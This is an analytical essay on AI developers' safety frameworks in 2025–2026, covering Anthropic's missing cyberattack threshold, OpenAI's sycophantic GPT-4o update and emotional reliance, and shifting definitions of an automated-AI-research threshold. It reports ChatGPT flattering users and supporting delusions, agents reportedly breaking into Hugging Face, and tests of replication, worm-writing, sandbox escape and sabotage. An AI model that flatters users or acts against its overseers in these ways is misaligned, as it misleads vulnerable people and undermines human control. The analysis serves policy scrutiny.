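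These results are strong evidence about small, poorly defended company networks but weaker evidence about well-defended targets, because the ranges had no active defenders and little security monitoring. The model failed on a range that simulated the systems used to run industrial equipment. It also found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, an isolated computer meant to contain it. But its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so it might have done better in a longer test.

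Anthropic decided against general release, largely because of these abilities. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. It monitored their use with classifiers for three kinds of activity: clearly prohibited work, such as building computer worms; high-risk work with some legitimate uses, such as developing exploits; and routine work that someone could abuse, such as looking for flaws. It did not block any of the three, because vetted defenders needed to make such requests. For future models on general release, Anthropic planned to block the first kind and, in many or most cases, the second.

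This was roughly the tiered access that the watch list had raised as a possibility, but by then the list no longer existed. Version 3 of the policy, which no longer listed cyber operations, had replaced version 2 on February 24, 2026. On the same day, Anthropic's staff first got broad access to an early version of the model that would make the subject urgent. There is no sign that the two events were connected.

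### Whether the policy required the restriction

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force when the company announced the model, has a table of capability thresholds with four rows:

- production of known chemical and biological weapons
- production of novel chemical and biological weapons
- AI systems with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage
- automated research and development in important fields

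None of the four rows covers cyberattack. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against all of them and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It added in a footnote that its decision not to release the model generally "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changed its earlier risk assessment, and Anthropic included one in the system card. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, a post on a mirror of the forum LessWrong, argues that the discussion came late because the launch partners had already been using the model for weeks. Whether it was late depends on whether giving a few large companies access counts as deploying a model publicly. Either way, Anthropic could have met this requirement by publishing the analysis and still sold the model to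 everyone.

Anthropic has since revised the policy three times, changing the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research. But *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, still has four rows, none of them for cyberattack. Anthropic listed that version as current in mid-November, seven months after the company withheld a model for its hacking ability, and had not set a level of hacking ability that would require it to withhold another.

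Anthropic doesn't seem to have explained this omission directly. The closest it comes is an appendix to its February *Risk Report* (2026) on how it chooses its priority threats. The company wants to focus on a small number, chosen mainly by how much damage they could do and how likely that damage is. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to think AI will change the pattern. It also puts more weight on preventing a threat when early warning signs are hard to get. The appendix mentions that threat-intelligence researchers monitor cyberattacks, but it does not assess cyberattacks against these criteria.

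One could argue from these criteria that cyberattacks do not need a threshold. They happen constantly, so a company should see warning signs before a disaster, and victims usually recover. Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and most cyberattacks are far less severe. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) understood the argument that cyber risk was not catastrophic enough on its own, but he still found its exclusion odd and thought that Anthropic needed to deal with it in practice.

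I̶t is hard to see how the argument survives Anthropic's own evidence about Mythos Preview.

Anthropic had described a sharp jump in cyberattack ability, which is the kind of specific reason its criteria treat as an exception. Its high bar for "catastrophic" also excludes a wide range of serious harm. The separate definition it uses for legal compliance includes more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage, and a cyberattack could do that much harm without destabilizing the world.

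Anthropic could have given cyberattacks more formal treatment without amending its policy, because the four threats in version 3.4 are only the minimum that each risk report must cover. According to rud.is, the August 2026 report has no chapter or rating for offensive cyber capability, even though that capability was the "single heaviest driver of change" in the document.

### OpenAI's thresholds in 2026

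OpenAI had cyber thresholds throughout this period. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* describes the Critical level as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or to plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

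As a precaution, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). OpenAI could still launch the model, but only with safeguards against misuse. Mythos Preview would very probably have met the High definition too, so Anthropic, which had no threshold, limited its model more strictly than OpenAI's High threshold would have required.

The Critical threshold had more effect. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organizations evaluate the model before release. Axios' *Anthropic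 sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release for this reason.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began a limited release two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full capabilities for a small group of testers. Both companies thus restricted their models' strongest hacking abilities to selected users.

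The main difference is that OpenAI's threshold applied before release and affected work inside the company. It also gave outsiders a public definition to judge the decision by. But the threshold probably wasn't the only reason for the pause. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI already had strong reasons to tighten its controls.

### Discretion without a rule

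A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* disagreed that the "RSP has failed to gate this release". In the commenter's more favourable reading, Anthropic saw a specific danger and limited access to address it, while its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dealt with other dangers.

There is a good case for this reading. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public when no rule required it to, and it acted faster than it could have written a good threshold. It could also tailor the restriction by giving the model to defenders, whom a crude threshold written in 2024 might have excluded. The decision was consistent with the policy, because version 3.1 explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause development when the policy did not require it.

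Anthropic set no test by which outsiders could judge when a model like Mythos Preview was safe enough for general release, and it could widen access without breaking its policy. By June it had made another powerful model, Claude Fable 5, publicly available. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called it the best model the public could use. That release may have been reasonable, but Anthropic alone decided which cyber safeguards were enough. In August, Axios quoted the company on a still stronger model, "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally", but Anthropic could change those plans at any time.

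Other parts of the policy constrain Anthropic a little. If a risk report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises to keep to that description or report significant changes. So if a risk report had described a restriction on cyber use, Anthropic could have to disclose that it had relaxed the restriction. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards when the cost is comparable, but only for its "prioritized risks". If these are the four risks in the table, which is a natural reading, Anthropic would have no obligation to match better cyber safeguards at OpenAI.

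A threshold would not have bound Anthropic permanently either, since it removed the implied promise to pause in version 3 of its policy. But to weaken a threshold, Anthropic has to get its board's approval, publish the new text and record the change, while it can reverse a voluntary restriction without any of those steps. The difference would matter most if a competitor released an equally capable model to everyone, because Anthropic would then lose customers by holding back.

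## Sycophancy and emotional reliance at OpenAI, a hazard found in use

Ten days after OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of hazards, it finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days but took longer to deal with a related problem, emotional reliance, in which people become attached to a chatbot at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Neither problem triggered an if-then commitment.

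### How the update passed review

A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear to gain their approval. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, such a model may exploit quirks in its human raters to make its answers look better without improving them.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to user ratings. After training a base model, OpenAI fine-tunes it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model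 used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 40% of the total score, the honest answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training pushes the model towards flattery. The flattering answer scores higher whenever ratings count for more than a third of the total.

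Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the new model, which are tests on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

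A few experts had doubts about the update, but all the other results were good, and OpenAI released it. It later said the decision was "the wrong call".

OpenAI had foreseen sycophancy and told its models to avoid it, but had not built a test to find out whether they did. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec had an entire section against it.

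### How users noticed

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. It had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. Users, AI experts and former executives soon complained that ChatGPT praised nearly any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans, as VentureBeat (2025) reported. By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see from users' feedback and their own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

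The recovery was quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people to the sycophantic model.

Users favored the model in the A/B test, yet users also complained about it. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy the praise when rating a single answer, but notice after a weekend of use that the model gives every idea the same praise.

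Complaints work best for detecting hazards that annoy people, and emotional reliance often doesn't. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, describes its early signs. In March 2025, before the update, Sam Altman and other executives received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, many users reacted with grief and anger, according to HMP Global's summary of a report in The Guardian, so a company that relied only on complaints would have concluded that withdrawing the model was the mistake.

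OpenAI also had relevant research. In late 2024 its safety researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. They had suspected that the new, more humanlike voice feature might worsen users' mental and social outcomes, but it made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use caused them, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often.

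The researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some staff thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI did not act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. A break reminder is easy to add and remove, so it needed much less evidence than a decision to withhold a model would have.

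### How many people are affected

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October, gave the company's first estimates of how often worrying conversations occurred in real use. To make them, OpenAI worked with clinicians to write detailed definitions of such conversations and of good and bad responses to them. The estimates are percentages, which the table converts to numbers of people using the 500 million weekly users of April 2025 and the 900 million reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

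| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, at 500 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 | 1,350,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 | 1,350,000 |

The rows overlap, because one person can show more than one sign, so they don't add up to a total.

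OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved. Rare conditions are hard to count because false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose 70 of every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 63 people correctly and about 100 wrongly. OpenAI acknowledged the problem but gave no error rates for its detection.

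The estimates also count people who show signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been in distress anyway, and some may have received useful advice. To measure the harm, OpenAI would need to know how these people would have fared without the chatbot, or with a better one.

OpenAI reported large improvements in its models. Clinicians who compared responses to difficult conversations found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. On OpenAI's automated test for emotional reliance, the share of acceptable answers rose from 50% to 97% between two versions of GPT-5. The exact figures should be read with some caution, because OpenAI wrote the definitions and ran the test, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The MIT lab that had worked on the earlier study also found that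 the newer model did significantly better in simulated mental-health crises, though it still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

In the same announcement, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. It already tested for suicide and self-harm, and after the April episode it had said it was adding tests for sycophancy. The new tests followed the study of heavy users by about seven months. OpenAI did not publish a score that a model had to reach before release.

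### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they sold a defective product and failed to warn of known dangers. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denied causing his death. The company pointed to his history of suicidal thoughts and argued that the harm came at least partly from his "misuse" or "unforeseeable use" of the chatbot.

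OpenAI's "unforeseeable" defence is hard to reconcile with its own testing, although defendants often list every defence available. In its account of the April update, the company had written that it already tested how its models answered questions about suicide.

Seven more suits followed in California in November. Two months later Stephanie Gray sued over the suicide of her son Austin Gordon, who was 40. She alleges that OpenAI designed the model in a way that encouraged "unhealthy dependencies", according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*. OpenAI called the death tragic and said it had kept improving how ChatGPT responds to distress.

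Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states announced suits on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that many of the claims resemble those the states had made against Meta, which had agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety.

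Oregon followed with a lawsuit on November 17, seeking at least $2.035 billion. The state claims that the new version of ChatGPT for teenagers did not alert parents when a child asked about suicide or eating disorders, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was building more safeguards and wanted rules for the whole industry.

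The evidence about the April update only partly supports these allegations. OpenAI trained the model on users' approval and released it because users liked it. But it withdrew the model when the flattery became obvious, which suggests it had not wanted that much flattery. The claim that OpenAI knew of a danger and was slow to act has better support, because of the delay over break reminders.

### Why no commitment applied

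The conditional commitments in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depend on a model's capabilities. The April update changed how GPT-4o tended to behave, and there is no sign that it made the model much more capable. The framework covers an incremental update only if it brings an unexpectedly significant increase in capability or otherwise has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. Even with a new capability threshold for emotional reliance, the framework might therefore not have covered this update.

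The persuasion category that OpenAI had just dropped probably wouldn't have helped either. Its scale measured how well a model could change people's minds, whereas a sycophantic model mostly agrees with what they already think.

It is less clear whether the harm is severe enough to meet OpenAI's threshold. That threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, whereas each case here involves one person, and the harm usually builds up over weeks or months. But OpenAI's definition does not require the harm to happen in a single event. By the lower estimate, 750,000 people show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If ChatGPT's answers led to death or grave injury for one in 250 of them, that would be 3,000 people. Nobody knows the real proportion, which could be far smaller, and ChatGPT could even prevent more deaths than it causes. OpenAI can't tell from its published estimates whether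 the harm meets its threshold.

Another criterion in the framework is whether a harm is immediate or beyond remedy. Emotional reliance as a whole fails this criterion because OpenAI can retrain a sycophantic model and a person who relies on it too much can recover. Its worst outcome, suicide, meets the criterion because it cannot be undone.

### Should the framework cover such harms?

OpenAI argues for a narrow framework on the grounds that the most severe risks should get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", while the rest of its safety work deals with lesser harms. These harms need different safeguards, since securing a model's weights against theft does not protect users from becoming emotionally reliant on it, and a developer can fix a flaw in a model's personality without halting development. The April rollback also supports Karnofsky's suggestion that developers may do better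 to react to gradual harms than to try to anticipate them.

The opposing argument is that a definition of severe harm is wrong if it can exclude a product that may be hurting some of a million vulnerable users every week. Reacting to harm also means that somebody gets hurt first. Radsch's objection to removing persuasion, that OpenAI had overlooked the danger to children and other vulnerable people, applies here too.

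The narrow view assumes that product policy can handle whatever the framework leaves out. xAI's chatbot Grok shows how that assumption can fail. In early 2026, users of the social network X had Grok alter photographs of real people, mostly women but also some children, to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. X announced restrictions in mid-January, after regulators in several countries had intervened, and the EU later banned AI tools for making such images. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 did not cover this. On malicious use, it concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that could kill more than a hundred people or do over $1 billion in damage. xAI could have foreseen the problem without a framework, since people had been making fake sexual images for years, but its ordinary product safeguards still failed to prevent it.

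OpenAI's product policy has become stricter since April 2025. On May 2 of that year, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even if it had only "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" of them. On April 15, it had made measurability a condition for tracking a hazard in its framework. OpenAI had good reason to set different standards for product launches and its framework, because delaying a personality update is much less disruptive than halting work on a new model. But the promise shows that a company can commit itself to act on a hazard it can't measure well.

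The promise is still weaker than a commitment in the framework. OpenAI made it in a blog post and set no threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the experts' doubts must be to stop a release. The framework's procedures for review by the Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee do not apply to the promise.

OpenAI has made other changes since then without adding emotional reliance to its Preparedness Framework. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in February 2026 it said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. In May it published a separate document for its legal duties, which covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting that framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*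 (Constantin, 2026). CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that on October 29 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including care and human agency, and admitted that current models did not yet fully reflect them. In April 2025, too, the model had behaved worse than the Model Spec described.

The stronger case is for keeping these harms out of a framework built around catastrophic capabilities and giving them a separate conditional commitment, which could depend on how a model behaves in use. OpenAI already estimates how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in distress, so it could publish a maximum rate and promise to restore the previous model if a new one exceeds it. The number would be uncertain, and OpenAI would have to revise it as its detection improved. It would also have to publish the measured rate regularly so that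 outsiders could tell whether it had kept the promise.

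## Automated AI research, a named threshold that kept being redefined

Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI set none for emotional reliance. Anthropic has had a threshold for automated AI research (AI systems building better AI) since October 2024, but has changed it four times. It worries that such systems could make AI advance faster than anyone can test it, and that the other hazards on its list could then arrive very quickly.

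### The replication threshold

In 2023 Anthropic was more worried about autonomous replication, in which a model acquires money and computers, runs copies of itself and avoids shutdown. Version 1.0 of its policy set the threshold at early signs of this ability in the laboratory. Testers would give a model tasks that a human expert could finish in 2 to 8 hours. The model would work without help, on a budget of about $1,000 per attempt. The five sample tasks included building a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys, writing a worm that spreads to poorly protected computers, and adding a feature to a piece of web software.

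A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it crossed the threshold if it passed half the tasks. This was a low bar, since a model that succeeded in only 7% of its attempts at a task would have about an even chance of passing it. But a model that crossed the threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic had to pause training if they weren't ready.

Anthropic deliberately set its test thresholds low because it wanted a warning while a model was still safe, with a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute. It planned to test again after every fourfold increase, so a model that narrowly missed a threshold would face another test before it used up the buffer. If Anthropic decided that a warning was a false alarm because the test had been too conservative, it could write new tests, amend the policy and resume training.

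Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) turned the threshold into a checkpoint, without a false alarm having prompted the change. A model reached the checkpoint when it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours. The task length stayed the same, but the consequence was weaker. Anthropic had to start testing for more advanced capabilities, and it only aimed to have met the ASL-3 security standard or to be close to it.

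Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold as a stand-in while it learned more about the danger, and that it no longer thought models at that level needed ASL-3 safeguards. This is fairly consistent with version 1.0, in which Anthropic wrote that such a model would be unlikely to survive in the real world but required the safeguards anyway, partly because someone might steal the model and improve it.

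### An argument in place of fixed tests

In 2024 Anthropic also replaced fixed pass marks with a requirement to make an affirmative case, an argument from all the available evidence that a model was far enough below each threshold. It said that fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger too early, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because it didn't think anyone could yet predict how large a buffer should be.

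Events in the policy's first year support these reasons. In a review, Anthropic admitted that it had already replaced the sample replication tasks with tests it considered better, although on one reading of the policy it should have amended the text first. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

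An affirmative case is stricter in one respect, because Anthropic has to treat a model as over the threshold if the case fails, but it is much harder to check. Under version 1.0, an outsider with access to the model could have run the five tasks and counted the passes. Careful readers can disagree about whether an affirmative case succeeds, and Anthropic's leadership makes the decision.

### Replacing a researcher, or doubling progress

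Version 2.0 gave a model two ways to cross the first AI-research threshold. It could be able to do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, or it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic would judge automation by the model's performance on representative tasks. It defined dramatic acceleration as one year in which the effective training compute of the world's best model grew, or looked set to grow, by as much as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

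To put a number on the average year, Anthropic multiplied three estimates:

- 4.2 for growth in the computing power used for training
- 2.8 for more efficient algorithms
- 3 for improvements made after the main training, which it called an informal estimate

The product is about 35. This growth compounds each year, so over two years it comes to 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic gave as roughly 1,000.

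Squaring the baseline also magnifies any error in it. If the informal estimate should have been 2 instead of 3, the average year would be about 23.5x and the threshold about 550x, less than half as high.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) lists the automation of an entry-level researcher as AI R&D-4 and dramatic acceleration as AI R&D-5. The definitions stayed almost the same, but Anthropic removed the reference to representative tasks, so the policy no longer indicated what kind of evidence would show that a model could replace a researcher.

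The split had more effect on the safeguards. In version 2.0, Anthropic had expected to need security against state hackers for the whole threshold, and especially for acceleration. After the split, it required that level of security for AI R&D-5 but only ASL-3 security for AI R&D-4. For AI R&D-4 it also promised an affirmative case on misalignment that would identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level.

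At AI R&D-4, Anthropic was more concerned about AI systems sabotaging work inside the company than about model theft. It gave this as one reason for not requiring ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees capable of stealing a model.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4.6

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. But it added that confidently ruling it out was becoming more difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had reported the same difficulty with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

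When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published an external version of the Opus 4.6 report with its February statement, so that it would not have to rely on the subjective assessments alone. Like the report, the affirmative case Anthropic had promised for AI R&D-4 was about misaligned models, so Anthropic did much of the extra work that crossing the threshold would have required.

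This was a sensible response to doubt, but it is unclear whether Anthropic met Version 2.2's requirement to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. In the February statement, Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. A company that finds it hard to rule out that its model has crossed a threshold may well be right that it hasn't, but the company will struggle to show that the model is far below.

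Declaring the threshold crossed would probably have made little practical difference, because Anthropic already had the ASL-3 security that AI R&D-4 required. The main additional work would have been the affirmative case, plus a further assessment to confirm that the model did not need the next level of safeguards.

### What doubling progress means

Two weeks later, Anthropic removed AI R&D-4. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, has a single threshold for automated research, which a model reaches if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This threshold is essentially AI R&D-5. Anthropic moved the concern about sabotage to a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act autonomously and deceive.

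Some readers found the new wording ambiguous, because it could mean either that AI doubled the rate of progress or that it doubled the productivity of researchers. In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) settled on the rate of progress. In its example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for an effective scaleup of 3 × 3 = 9x. A year at double the rate contains two normal years of progress, and because the gains multiply, the scaleup is 9 × 9 = 81x rather than 18x.

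Doubling researchers' productivity would usually achieve much less. Anthropic notes that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. To extend its example, suppose that computing power still grows 3x, because more productive researchers can improve algorithms but can't immediately build more chips or data centres.

| Hypothetical year | Growth in computing power | Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Effective scaleup | Normal years of progress |
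|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3x | 3x | 9x | 1 |
| Productivity doubles, and algorithmic progress speeds up by half | 3x | 5.2x | 15.6x | 1.25 |
| Productivity doubles, and so does algorithmic progress | 3x | 9x | 27x | 1.5 |
| Overall progress doubles | 3x | 27x | 81x | 2 |

Even if doubled productivity doubled algorithmic progress, the year would bring only one and a half normal years of progress. To reach 81x without extra computing power, researchers would have to make three years of algorithmic progress in one year. The ambiguity in version 3.0 therefore mattered a great deal, and Anthropic chose the reading that makes the threshold harder to reach.

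The fall from 1,000x in the older versions to 81x does not mean Anthropic lowered the threshold. The 9x yearly figure is only an illustration and leaves out improvements made after training, which Anthropic's 35x estimate included.

Version 3.1 also changed the baseline. Anthropic would now compare progress with the rate it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research, rather than with the average for 2018 to 2024. This comparison is closer to what Anthropic wants to know, but Anthropic can only estimate that rate. The threshold would also count as crossed only if it was plausible that automation was responsible for much of the doubling and that the trend could lead to still faster progress.

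Anthropic added a second way to cross the threshold that doesn't depend on the rate of progress. A model crosses if it could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Under AI R&D-4, a model only had to be able to replace one entry-level researcher.

This was the threshold for automated research that Anthropic used when it judged the catastrophic risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be low.

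### The case that version 3.4 excludes

By July, Anthropic's staff had found another problem with version 3.1. It could count as doubling a case where AI tools made research much faster than it would otherwise be, even if overall progress stayed level or slowed because something else was holding it back.

For example, suppose progress used to run at 9x a year, but chip shortages and a lack of new ideas would now slow it to 3x without AI tools. If AI tools bring it back to 9x, developers make as much progress in one year as they would have made in two years without the tools, since 3 × 3 = 9. The overall trend would still show no acceleration.

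Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) excludes this case. Progress now has to be double both the rate expected without AI and the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. In the example, it would have to reach 81x. Anthropic also tightened the last condition, which now requires that the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, not just that it could.

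Anthropic says the threshold should identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, there may be a strong argument that the trend will simply continue. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The exclusion fits this purpose, but it could leave Anthropic unprepared. In the example, AI tools already do a great deal of the research, and progress could speed up sharply if the chip shortage ended. Anthropic would be ready only if it had seen the change coming, since the definition also covers acceleration that it expects. Crossing the threshold also requires Anthropic to get an outside review of any risk report from which it has removed important information, so a higher threshold can postpone that review.

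### Correcting errors or moving the line

| Version | What a model has to do | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pass half of a set of replication tasks | |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Replace an entry-level researcher, or double the 2018–2024 rate of progress | Adds a new hazard, and makes replication a checkpoint |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | The same, as two thresholds | Lowers the expected security for the first and raises the minimum for the second |
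| 3.0 (February 2026) | Double the 2018–2024 rate | Harder to cross, although sabotage gets its own threshold |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Replace all research staff, or double the rate expected without AI | Adds a second way to cross, and rules out the easier reading of doubling |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Replace all research staff, or double both that rate and the fastest earlier one | Harder to cross |

There is good evidence that Anthropic was correcting errors. It warned in 2023 that its replication tasks were placeholders and would almost certainly change. The two readings of version 3.0 were far apart, and the earlier definition was flawed, given what Anthropic wanted to detect, because it covered the case that version 3.4 excludes. Anthropic also published its reasons for each change, and some changes made the policy broader. For instance, a model can cross the sabotage threshold long before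 it can replace a researcher.

The direction and timing of the changes support the less charitable reading. Since 2024, most changes to the definition have made the threshold harder to cross, and Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 just as it was struggling to show that its models were below it. On its website, Anthropic called the April updates minor and wrote that they did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's changelog it mentioned "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

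Anthropic openly said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. It argued that a single company might be unable to put the safeguards for those levels in place, and that thresholds had proved hard to measure, as with biological weapons. The first argument helps explain why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in the same revision, but not why it removed AI R&D-4, since it already had the required security and was writing sabotage reports. The second argument does apply to AI R&D-4, but it applies at least as well to the threshold Anthropic kept, because estimating how fast AI would advance without AI's help is hardly less subjective than judging whether a model can do a junior researcher's job.

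Anthropic had little to gain by avoiding AI R&D-4, which is another reason to doubt that it removed the threshold to escape the safeguards. More likely, it no longer found the threshold useful once it had a separate one for sabotage. Even so, outsiders lost an early warning. If Anthropic had kept AI R&D-4, it would eventually have had to announce that its models could do the work of a junior researcher, or explain why it still thought they could not. Under version 3.4, a model can reach that level without crossing the threshold for automated research.

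Anthropic could make future changes easier to judge by assessing each new model against both the old and new definitions for about a year after a revision. Readers could then see whether a model would have crossed the old threshold. In every revision from 3.0 to 3.4 that defines the threshold, Anthropic also wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but it had not added any by version 3.4.

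## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and the rules for changing a commitment

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. Its changes to the threshold for automated AI research mostly affected when a commitment applied. In version 3.0, it also changed what it would do once the commitment applied, and stopped promising to pause whenever its safeguards weren't ready.

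### Who can change the policy

Under version 3.4 of the policy, a change starts with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies the officer as Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company. The board then approves the change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

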